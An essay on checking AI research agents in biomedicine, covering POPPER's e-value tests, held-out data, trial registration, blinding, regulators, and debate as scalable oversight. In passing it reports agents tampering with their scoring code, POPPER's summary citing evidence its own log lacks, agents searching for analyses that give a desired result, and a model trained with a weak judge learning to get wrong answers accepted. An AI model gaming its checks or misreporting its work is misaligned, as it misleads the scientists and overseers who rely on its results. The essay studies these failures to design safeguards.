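With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p. The logs of POPPER's runs are consistent with κ = 0.5, since they show an e-value of 0.5 for a p-value of 1. The formula also meets the definition of an e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is 1.

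Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0625. Their e-values are 2.5, 5 and 2, and the product is 25. That passes the threshold of 20, which limits false positives to 5%. A test with a p-value above 0.25 has an e-value below 1, so it reduces the product. Unsuccessful tests therefore count against the agent, which doesn't happen when a researcher reports only the best of many analyses. The drawback is that evidence builds up slowly. A p-value of 0.05 has an e-value of only 2.2, so it takes four such results to reach 20.

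The guarantee holds only under three conditions. If the main claim is false, the null hypothesis of every test derived from it must be true. The agent must choose each test without seeing the data that test will use, which is why POPPER's design agent sees only column names and short descriptions. Each p-value must also be valid given the data already used in earlier tests, which is hard to ensure when several tests draw on the same table.

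### How often POPPER is wrong

Huang and colleagues set POPPER to allow 10% false positives, which lowers the threshold to 10. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real datasets and counted how many the system approved. Two of the three collections covered genes that might regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, proteins that immune cells use as signals. The third came from published research in six fields, including biology and economics.

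| | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses approved by POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same, without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| The same, combining p-values by an older method (Fisher's) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses approved by POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Both safeguards matter, and so does the underlying model. These results come from Claude Sonnet 3.5; with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER approved 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

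An 8% error rate doesn't mean that 92% of approved hypotheses are true, because that share also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If 100 of 1,000 interleukin-2 hypotheses are true, POPPER will approve about 58 true ones and 74 false ones. Huang and colleagues give the same warning about their own system.

The team also gave 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks to nine computational biologists, two tasks each. POPPER's error rates were similar to the biologists', and it finished almost ten times faster. The difference in speed is well established, but equal accuracy isn't, because only nine of the tasks involved false hypotheses, too few to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 25%.

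POPPER approved the false claim that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2, even though its mathematics was correct. The first two tests gave p-values of 0.0543 and 1, for a combined e-value of about 1.1. The third test was meant to check whether DNA variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2, but the agent instead checked whether those variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in a type of white blood cell. They did, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion, which raised the combined e-value to about a million. Variants near a gene often affect that gene, so this result was not evidence that RAB39A regulates interleukin-2.

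A laboratory could limit such damage by capping the e-value of any one test at, say, 5. The guarantee would still hold, because a cap can only lower the total. RAB39A would have ended at 5.4 and failed. But the cap would also reject some true claims. LCP2, a gene that does regulate interleukin-2, passed with a total of 22.7, nearly all of it from one test, and would have ended at 2 with the cap.

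The test that decided LCP2's case was also weak. It showed that LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere, which is also true of many genes that don't regulate interleukin-2. In the RAB39A run, the design agent had rejected this kind of test for that reason. POPPER's measured error rates may not reflect this problem, because shuffling the columns breaks the misleading links in real data along with the meaningful ones. On unshuffled data, genes that are active in immune cells but don't regulate interleukin-2 might pass much more often than 8% of the time.

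### Held-out data and negative controls

The simplest way to guard against chance patterns is to hide some patients' data from the agent and test its findings on those patients. This removes most false positives that arose by chance, as the second, independent test of the liver drugs did. OpenScientist's predictions of who would die sooner were convincing largely because its developers tested them on people whose data the agent had not trained on.

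Held-out data become a weaker test each time the agent uses them. If the agent sees that its hypothesis failed, revises it and tries again, it gradually fits the held-out data too. If a useless hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass in 20 independent attempts. A person or program outside the agent's control should therefore keep the data and count the attempts.

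A language model's training data may also have included papers about the hidden data. The datasets in the Kosmos audit are public, and researchers had published papers on them years earlier. One solution is to give the agent only papers from before a cut-off date and test it on later findings. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a database of biomedical papers from before 2024 and compared its proposals with 177 relationships that researchers reported during 2024. This works only if the model's training ended before the cut-off, and a match shows that somebody published the relationship, not that it is true.

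Held-out patients from the same hospital share its biases, which a negative control can sometimes reveal. A negative control repeats the analysis in a case where the true answer is known to be no. The laughter signature and the shuffled copy of the myeloma data that OpenScientist's developers used were both negative controls. For drug X, an analyst could check whether people who take it have fewer injuries from drunk driving. The drug can't plausibly prevent those injuries, so a difference would suggest that its users drink less, which could also explain their healthier livers.

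A reassuring result from a negative control is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because each control can reveal only the biases it shares with the main analysis. If drug X's users have as many of these injuries as the comparison group, drinking is a less likely explanation, but the users may still weigh less or see a doctor more often.

### Running all the defensible analyses

Agents make it easy to search for an analysis that gives the desired result, as in the vitamin D experiment, but also to run every reasonable analysis and report them all. For drug X, an analyst might have two ways to define scarring, three ways to handle missing records, two age ranges, two lists of factors to adjust for and two lengths of follow-up. That makes 48 combinations, which an agent could run in an afternoon. If drug X appears to help in 46 of them, the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. If it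 appears to help in only five, a report that presents just one of those five is misleading.

All 48 results come from the same patients, so they are not independent evidence. The analyst can estimate how often chance alone would produce, say, 20 significant results by repeatedly shuffling which patients are recorded as having taken the drug and rerunning all 48 analyses each time.

A scientist who knows the field should decide which analyses belong on the list before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an agent biased toward positive results could fill the list with near-copies of an analysis that produces one. Some analyses are also better than others, and counting a poor one equally with a good one can hide a real effect.

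### Records that link each sentence to its evidence

All these checks require a record of what the agent did, which some systems now store automatically. Claude Science, a research application that Anthropic launched on 30 June 2026, keeps the code, software environment and conversation behind every figure and table, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science* product page. A separate reviewer agent flags wrong citations, numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match their code. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, reports that the reviewer does this before the user receives the results.

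POPPER's run on LCP2 contains the sort of error such a reviewer should catch. In the first test, the agent wrongly concluded that the data were missing, so the test never ran properly and the agent recorded a p-value of 1. The second test found no interactions between LCP2 and the proteins that control interleukin-2, also with a p-value of 1. Yet the system's final summary describes a "strong correlation" in the first test and "significant physical interactions" in the second. The conclusion was correct, but half of the evidence the summary gave for it did not exist. Anyone could find this quickly by comparing those two claims with the log.

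Anthropic's product page doesn't report the share of errors that its reviewer catches, or how often it raises false alarms. Mackenzie reports in *The Scientist* that researchers praised many of the application's features but thought its reasoning needed improvement. Faulty reasoning is a different kind of problem from a mismatch between text and code, because a sentence can match its code exactly and the conclusion drawn from that code can still be wrong.

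An analysis can also be completely recorded and still use the wrong data. In a 2026 article for Anthropic, Laura Luebbert, who develops tools for tracking virus outbreaks, describes how her team asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. For one request about Ebola, the right answer was 266 sequences, but one model returned 106, 15 and 5 on three attempts. The set of 106 looked plausible but contained no sequences from Guinea, and using it moved the estimated start of the 2014 outbreak from January to April. A reviewer who checked only that the code produced the April date would have approved the result.

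Repeating the request would have exposed the problem with little effort, since three different answers can't all be right. Luebbert and her colleagues also built a conventional program that retrieves the sequences the same way every time. With it, every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. When a routine step has a known correct procedure, a fixed program is easier to trust than an agent that works out the procedure again on each run.

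### Should every claim come with an attempt to refute it?

Fa and Culjak propose that, as a general rule, every claim an agent draws from existing data should come with the best available attempt to refute it, such as a search for confounding or for analytic choices that make the result disappear. Scientists have long known they should do this, but a serious attempt took time they could spend on the next paper. With an agent, it takes almost none of their time, so Fa and Culjak argue that authors no longer have a good excuse for leaving it out. They also want journals to require data and code in runnable form, so that reviewers can use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

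Their proposal lets the agent that made the claim also act as its critic. This is a weakness because the agent can choose a test that its claim is sure to pass. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are true, and that a demanding test passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Of the 27 claims that pass, 9 are true, or 33%. If the agent instead picks an easy test that passes 90% of both true and false claims, only 10% of those that pass are true, the same share as before the test. Every report would still contain a section on how the claim survived refutation, and readers might trust the claim more without good reason.

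An agent can choose evidence badly without being dishonest. In a sample run that Yang and colleagues published, an agent proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and then evaluated its own idea by looking for supporting studies "to strengthen the hypothesis". When its searches for a direct link found nothing, it concluded that the idea was new and still plausible, and looked for more general support. It never searched for evidence against the idea. This is only one run, but people often make the same mistake.

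POPPER's tests can reject only the null hypothesis, so they gather evidence for a claim. This makes POPPER a weaker counterexample than its name suggests. When the claim about LCP2 failed its first two tests, the evidence total fell only to a quarter, and the system kept looking for better evidence. A critic of the kind Fa and Culjak want would have asked what else could explain LCP2's activity in immune tissue.

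The proposal would work better if a different agent chose the tests and its developers rewarded it for finding real faults. A laboratory could measure this critic's accuracy by including claims the laboratory knows to be false, some from confounded data as well as some from shuffled data. The critic's refutations also need checking, because an agent told to refute a claim can usually find some analysis in which the effect disappears. In the vitamin D experiment, the agent told to find no link did so with an analysis too imprecise to detect one. A refutation should count only if its test could have detected the effect.

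### Bias in how people collected the data

No critic can make up for information that nobody recorded. Suppose a laboratory runs all its samples of scarred liver on one machine and all its healthy samples on another. Randomly chosen genes would also differ between the two groups, and comparing them might reveal the problem. But nobody could tell which differences came from scarring and which from the machines. The laboratory would have to run new samples of both kinds on the same machine.

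Missing patients can be harder to detect. Suppose drug X does nothing, and scarring worsens in 50 of 100 people who take it and 50 of 100 who don't. Thirty of the people who get worse on the drug feel ill, stop taking it and go to another hospital. The first hospital's records now show that scarring worsened in 20 of 70 people on drug X, or 29%, compared with 50% of those not on it. A held-out half of the records and most of the 48 analyses would show much the same gap, and every number in the agent's report would match the output of its code.

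If the hospital had recorded who left and why, an analyst could adjust for some of this. Without those records, an analyst can calculate how many people would have to be missing to explain the gap, but can't tell whether that many are. To find out, someone has to find the 30 patients and examine their livers.

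## Which institutional checks work in biomedicine, and would they work for AI agents?

In a randomised trial of drug X, the 30 missing patients would be harder to overlook, because many medical journals ask for a diagram that accounts for everyone who joined. Regulators, journals and funders have added many such rules over the past few decades, often because researchers with careers or money at stake had got around weaker ones. Agents and their makers face similar pressures, but some of the rules would have to change to work on software.

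### Registering trials in advance

Registration requires investigators to declare a primary outcome in a public database before they know the results. This stops them from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most favourable one as the main result. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did, and neither was a clear success. One ended early, and the other measured the thickness of artery walls and found no reduction in heart disease or deaths. All of the newer trials but none of the older ones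 had registered before publication.

Twelve of the newer trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to choose an outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the older rate.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't prove registration caused the drop. At about the same time, ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became directly involved in many more of the trials. A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop. About half of the older trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the newer ones. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, 7 of 14 older ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 newer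 ones.

Eighteen of the 25 newer trials were first funded before 2000, so most of the investigators must have registered partway through. Registering then would still have prevented them from choosing an outcome to suit the results, provided they had not yet seen any. Trial size may matter too. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading journals. Between 2010–2015 and 2021–2025, the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%, and the share without a significant result rose from 60% to 75%. The journals had begun to require registration long before this. The first period included only five trials, though, so the rise in null results could be due to chance.

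Registration also fails when nobody compares the registry with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for 67 new trials in five leading medical journals and found 58 that needed a correction. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that these papers left out 354 declared outcomes and added 357 undeclared ones, without telling readers. These totals include minor outcomes, so they don't show how often a trial's main conclusion changed. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

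The equivalent for a research agent is a log of every hypothesis it considered and every analysis it ran. The log is easier to produce than a trial registration because the software that runs the agent can write it automatically. It has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, and an outside body should hold a dated copy. A program could then compare the log with the final report and flag any analysis the report omits, a check that Goldacre's team had to do by hand.

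Even a complete log of one run doesn't show how many runs there were, so a company could run an agent 20 times in private and publish only the log of the best run. Trial investigators have less opportunity to do this, because each trial needs ethical approval, hospitals and patients, and someone would notice the unpublished trials. Whoever controls an important dataset could address this by releasing it only to registered projects and counting their attempts. That would work for hospital records, but not for data that anyone can download.

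### Randomisation and blinding

Randomisation guards against confounding, which misled researchers about beta-carotene and about hormone therapy after menopause. Observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy protects the heart, partly because the women who chose it tended to be healthier and better off. The Women's Health Initiative then assigned women at random to hormones or a placebo, and the combination of oestrogen and progestin increased heart disease. This is the only newer trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample that found significant harm on its primary outcome.

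Blinding means hiding who received which treatment. It guards against a different error, people seeing what they expect to see. Noseworthy and colleagues tested this directly in a Canadian multiple sclerosis trial, described in 1994, in which two neurologists examined each patient, one who knew the treatment and one who didn't. Plasma exchange with two drugs seemed to help according to the neurologists who knew the treatment, but not according to those who didn't. In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 trials that had used both kinds of assessor and found that those who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio.

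In 2020, Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in their results. Blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways, which could hide an effect, so the comparisons within single trials are more convincing. Blinding probably matters much less when the outcome is death than when it is a doctor's impression of how well someone walks. It fails when side effects reveal who is on the drug.

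Laboratories can randomise and blind an agent's experiments in the same way, by having a robot assign drugs to random positions on a plate and label the samples with codes. They can also blind the agent's analysis. For example, a laboratory could give an agent the vitamin D survey with the depression scores shuffled among the participants, freeze the code the agent writes, and only then run it on the real scores. An agent told to find a link could still choose a method that favours one, but it could not keep trying versions until the link appeared.

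An agent is easier to blind than a hospital colleague, because a new copy of a model has no memory of the experiment and can't learn about it from coworkers' conversations. However, file names, dates or batch numbers can reveal the group assignments. Agents have tampered with the code that scores them, so the key to the labels should be on a system the agent can't access.

### Testing in stages

Staged approval limits how many people an error can hurt. In 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time, after monkeys had tolerated much larger doses. All six volunteers who received it suffered organ failure within a day, though they survived. The small first stage limited the harm to six people. But the doctors had dosed all six within about an hour and a half, so they couldn't learn from the first volunteer's reaction. European regulators later advised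 waiting between volunteers when a drug is first given to people.

Later, larger trials catch errors that smaller trials miss. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol in early trials. Its Phase III trial then compared it with a placebo in about 15,000 patients, all taking a standard cholesterol drug. The death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), according to *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*, and the drug never reached the market.

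*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 trials with at least 10,000 participants each. Only 33 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, although 17 aimed only to show that a treatment was no worse than another. The very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller ones before them. On average, however, large and small trials of the same treatment agreed, so the early stages are informative.

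A trial stage protects people only if it measures the outcome that matters. The heart-rhythm drugs passed their early tests because investigators counted extra heartbeats rather than deaths. Good drugs can also fail a stage, and those errors are harder to notice because nobody tests the drugs further.

Laboratories could extend an agent's freedom in stages too. A person might approve every experiment at first, then only expensive ones, then a random sample. But even if an agent makes no serious error in 100 reviewed experiments, its true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, it would make about 300 serious errors in 10,000 unreviewed experiments. Developers also replace the model behind an agent every few months, whereas a drug is the same molecule in Phase III as in Phase I. A new model should have to repeat at least part of the earlier stages, since its predecessor's record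 may not apply to it.

### Judges who didn't make the claim

While a large trial is running, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results for each group, and the investigators stay blinded. The committee can recommend stopping if the treatment is doing harm or has clearly succeeded. One such committee recommended ending the torcetrapib trial in December 2006. The committee needs strict rules, because testing the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% threshold gives a useless treatment about a 14% chance of appearing to work.

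Even with strict rules, trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because they stop when the results happen to look good. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared such trials with trials of the same treatments that did not stop early. The relative risk was on average 29% lower in the trials that stopped early, making the treatments look considerably more effective.

Regulators separate the people who make claims from those who judge them on a larger scale. FDA reviewers, for example, saw the unsuccessful antidepressant trials that never reached the journals. But regulators can misjudge. In 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted to accept its one favourable trial as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it the next year based on a surrogate endpoint, amyloid clearance. Three advisers resigned, and the manufacturer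 dropped the drug in 2024.

Financial ties may do less damage when someone else controls the outcome and the data. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 newer trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, and every paper that included a disclosure had at least one author with a consulting relationship with industry. Almost all of those trials still reported that the treatment did not work.

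Research agents seldom face external checks. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that run the full cycle of proposing, testing and revising ideas. Seven only reran their own procedures, and one had a check that its developers described but nobody outside had confirmed. Only one had an external check built into the cycle, and it was older than language-model agents. Most of these systems do computing research, where external checks require fewer resources than in biomedicine.

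A monitoring committee works partly because it knows more than the people making the claim. With agents, the developer usually knows more, since it has the run records and outsiders have only the announcement. An effective committee for agents would need the full log, test results that the agent never sees, authority to halt a run, and funding that doesn't depend on its verdict. Google DeepMind is funding independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist in the laboratory. That is better than testing them all itself, but the scientists' independence depends on whether they can choose the hypotheses and publish the failures.

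### What journals can enforce

Journals usually decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, which favours positive ones. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods beforehand, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the researchers find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the two formats in psychology. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, so publication bias probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

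Agents suit this format well, because they can write a detailed plan in minutes and have no career that a negative result could harm. But reviewers have limited time, so if agents submitted thousands of plans, journals would have to ration them, perhaps by accepting only plans that a laboratory has already promised to carry out.

Sharing data lets others find errors that aren't visible in a paper. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 on 526 trials submitted there. He judged that 44% of the trials contained false data when he had each patient's data, but 2% when he had only the manuscript. The editors asked for data from some trials because they already distrusted them, which explains part of the difference.

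A promise to share data is a much weaker check than the data itself. In 2022, Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it, and 7% did so. Journals should therefore require the data, code and log before they review an agent's findings. The data could still be made up, which AI has made easier. Laboratory instruments could add a digital signature to each file as they record it, so that anyone can detect later changes.

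Retraction is slow, and many scientists don't notice it. The Aβ∗56 paper took 18 years to be retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) looked at 13,252 passages in which biomedical papers cited retracted work, and only about 5% mentioned the retraction. An agent can check every reference against a database of retractions in seconds, but it may still repeat a retracted claim from its training without citing any paper. A log that links each proposal to its sources would also let a laboratory find every project that relied on a retracted paper.

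Journals' rules on AI mostly concern authorship and disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has advised since 2023 that an AI system can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors must say how they used one. These rules make a person answerable for errors, but a disclosure such as "we used an agent to analyse the data" doesn't show how many analyses the agent ran.

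Google DeepMind suggests short "Human-AI Interaction Cards" that record the prompts and outputs behind a paper's key insights. These cards would show where a successful idea came from, but the failed ideas would still be missing. Many journals forbid reviewers from using agents, though some reviewers do so secretly. The company also wants journals to allow this use, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors.

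### Paying for replication

Scientists have little reason to repeat one another's experiments, because journals and universities reward new findings. Public funders can change this by paying for replication. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has started a programme called Replication to Enhance Research Impact, in which scientists put forward their own promising findings and the NIH pays independent contract laboratories to repeat the main experiments. Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the NIH in 2025, has made replication one of the agency's priorities.

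If scientists volunteer their findings, those who doubt their own results are unlikely to come forward, so the programme can confirm useful findings but can't measure how often findings fail. It also needs enough volunteers, and a failed replication could embarrass them.

The heart trials show what publicly funded research can find when the funder chooses the question. According to Kaplan and Irvin, regulators had already approved all of the treatments, and earlier studies had examined nearly all of them, but only two of the 25 newer large public trials showed a benefit. A modelling study they cite estimated that the Women's Health Initiative hormone trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent, largely because many women stopped taking the hormones.

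A fund for checking agents could randomly select findings from all those an agent's developer has announced. At the cancer project's average of $53,000, repeating 50 experiments would cost $2.65 million, much less than a typical Phase II trial. If 40% held up, the true rate for all the announced findings would probably be between about 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but nobody has an estimate even that precise for any research agent in biomedicine.

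Governments are spending more on laboratories than on this kind of audit. Google DeepMind cites $100 million in US National Science Foundation funding for a network of automated laboratories, and proposes that public institutes rent bench space to researchers who want to test computational predictions. With more capacity, agents' users could test more ideas, but they would mostly test the ones they hope are true. Reserving a small share of the bench time for randomly chosen findings would make the results much more informative.

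### What regulators ask of AI evidence

The FDA's main document on the subject, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a nonbinding draft. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it recommends seven steps. The company states the question, defines exactly what the model will do, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is reliable enough, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate.

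Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium. High-risk models have to meet stricter standards, and the company has to tell the FDA more about them.

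The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out a similar approach in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). Its rules for decisive late-stage trials closely resemble preregistration. The company must freeze its models and data-processing methods before anyone learns which patients received the drug. The EMA treats results from any later change as exploratory, so they can't confirm that the drug works. A model also can't keep learning during the trial.

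In January 2026, the two agencies jointly published ten principles, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). One is to keep traceable records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions, which is close to the log described above. But each principle is only a few lines long, and none sets thresholds or penalties.

These documents treat an agent's work very differently depending on the stage.

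| What the agent does | FDA draft | EMA paper |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a drug target or ranks compounds to test | Not covered | Can be low impact if errors affect only the developer |
| Predicts toxicity to reduce animal testing | Covered | Covered, with stricter testing if it affects patients' safety |
| Analyses the main outcome of a late-stage trial | Covered | Covered, and the model must be frozen beforehand |
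| Drafts documents for regulators | Not covered if it doesn't affect safety or the reliability of results | Needs close human supervision for product information |

Most of what Robin, Co-Scientist and Kosmos do is in the first row. The EMA makes an exception when a company uses discovery results as evidence in an application, and then expects the company to follow the principles for preclinical work. Drug companies support the general exclusion. EFPIA, the European industry federation, argues in its *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* that uses with no effect on a drug's benefits, risks or regulatory decisions should stay outside the regulators' remit.

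The exclusion makes sense for a new molecule, since a bad target wastes the company's money and later trials should expose it. It makes less sense for approved drugs. Agents often propose new uses for them, as with vorinostat for liver scarring, and doctors in many countries can prescribe them for uses that regulators never assessed. A published claim could therefore reach patients without passing through another stage. Other laboratories can also lose money by building on false leads, as happened with the depression gene studies.

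Other rules may not fill this gap soon. Most uses of AI in drug development fall outside the strict "high-risk" requirements of the EU's AI Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act under which the EMA would issue guidance that covers preclinical research, but that guidance would not be binding either (Ropes & Gray, *Black boxes, white coats and red tape*, 2026).

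In June 2026, the US FDA was still working on a final version of the 2025 draft, which had received more than 1,400 comments, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have also asked the agency to set clear goals and measures of success for its proposed pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials.

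Changes in leadership make the timetable hard to predict. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer both left during 2026. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. The acting commissioner is leaving too, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA* in December. The FDA (2026) still describes a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority.

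### Do these checks slow useful work too much?

Every check takes time, and patients can die while they wait for a treatment that works. A small company or university laboratory may lack the staff to keep detailed records and answer a committee's questions. If the rules for agents were as demanding as those for drug trials, many scientists would stop using agents or use them without telling anyone.

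Some checks are much faster than their reputation suggests. In March 2020, British researchers began the RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19, using short forms and taking outcomes mostly from routine health records. By mid-June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine didn't help. The FDA had authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March without a trial of that kind, and withdrew the authorisation in June. RECOVERY was unusually quick because thousands of patients were already in hospital and the outcome was measured after only 28 days, so a trial of a treatment for liver scarring could not be as fast.

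Checks can be stricter where errors have worse consequences, as the FDA and the EMA both propose. Suppose an outside review of an agent's claim costs $5,000, 30% of the claims are false, and the review catches half of the false ones. Each review then has a 15% chance of stopping a false lead, so it pays for itself if a false lead would waste more than about $33,000. It isn't worth doing before a $2,000 cell test, but before an average Phase II trial it would save almost $9 million per claim. This calculation leaves out delays and the wrongful rejection of good ideas, which would raise the threshold, and harm to patients, which would lower it.

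This approach depends on an honest estimate of the consequences of an error, and the developer usually makes the first estimate. The FDA encourages companies to discuss theirs with the agency early, but a laboratory working on discovery has no regulator to consult. Judging each proposal separately can also hide the total loss from errors. One false lead that wastes a $2,000 cell test hardly matters, but 10,000 of them waste $20 million, so a laboratory should limit an agent's total spending as well as its spending on any one test.

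## What does the biomedical record imply for scalable oversight?

A spending limit caps the damage from an agent's bad proposals but doesn't improve its next one. To do that, developers have to reward good work during training, including work they can't fully judge. Three of the best-known methods are debate, splitting a question into parts that people can check, and training on easy tasks in the hope that good behavior carries over to hard ones. All three can improve the argument about whether drug X slows liver scarring, but each eventually depends on a fact nobody has measured.

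### Debate before a judge

Suppose two AI models debate drug X before a liver specialist. The model defending the drug cites hospital records showing less scarring in people who take it, and a cell test in which it reduced collagen. Its opponent objects that the drug may have poisoned the cells and that people who take it may drink less alcohol. The defender answers with measurements showing that treated cells survived as well as untreated ones, which the specialist can confirm from the data. It adds that the records analysis adjusted for age, weight and visits to the doctor. The opponent points out that the hospital never recorded how much anyone drank.

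By now the debate has settled the question about the cells and reduced a long report to one point of disagreement. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that an honest model could lead the judge to a step the judge can check. But here the deciding step is how much drug X's users drink, and neither model can point to an answer. If the judge must still pick a winner, the more persuasive model wins, and training on that verdict rewards persuasion. A judge who can answer "unresolved" can instead tell the laboratory what to measure, which is probably the most useful result of a debate about drug X.

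Debate might have exposed some past errors sooner, since a model rewarded for finding faults could have pointed to the Aβ∗56 images or the small samples in the depression gene studies. But in 1990 neither a model nor a careful human reader would have had evidence that beta-carotene causes cancer.

The experiment closest to biomedicine used claims about Covid-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, to judge whether claims were true before and after hearing from AI models. When two models argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single model argued for a randomly assigned side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single model did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, about half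 of whom changed their minds.

The researchers took the right answers from published papers, and the models could cite relevant sources. Debate therefore helped people recognise facts that somebody had already measured, but no paper reports those facts for drug X.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, while a single adviser again made no significant difference. Accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to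 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In groups of three copies of one model, a judge that was right but outnumbered changed its answer 26% of the time, while one that was wrong and outnumbered corrected its answer only 18% of the time. AI judges also agreed only weakly with experts about biomedical hypotheses, so a laboratory that replaces its human judges with models should measure how much worse the models' judgments are.

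In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles to investigate why debate helps in some cases and not in others. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit.

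Both conditions are hard to meet in biomedicine. Nobody knows how accurate a critic is on new hypotheses until laboratories have tested many of them, and a judge can check an objection only if the relevant data exist. More rounds of criticism don't remove this limit. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* starts from the hypothesis that a critique of a critique is easier to assess than the critique itself. That may be true of an argument about statistics, but further critiques can't supply missing data, such as how much alcohol drug X's users drink.

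Developers can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model instead of people as the judge. When the trained model faced a weaker judge alone, it learned to get wrong solutions accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

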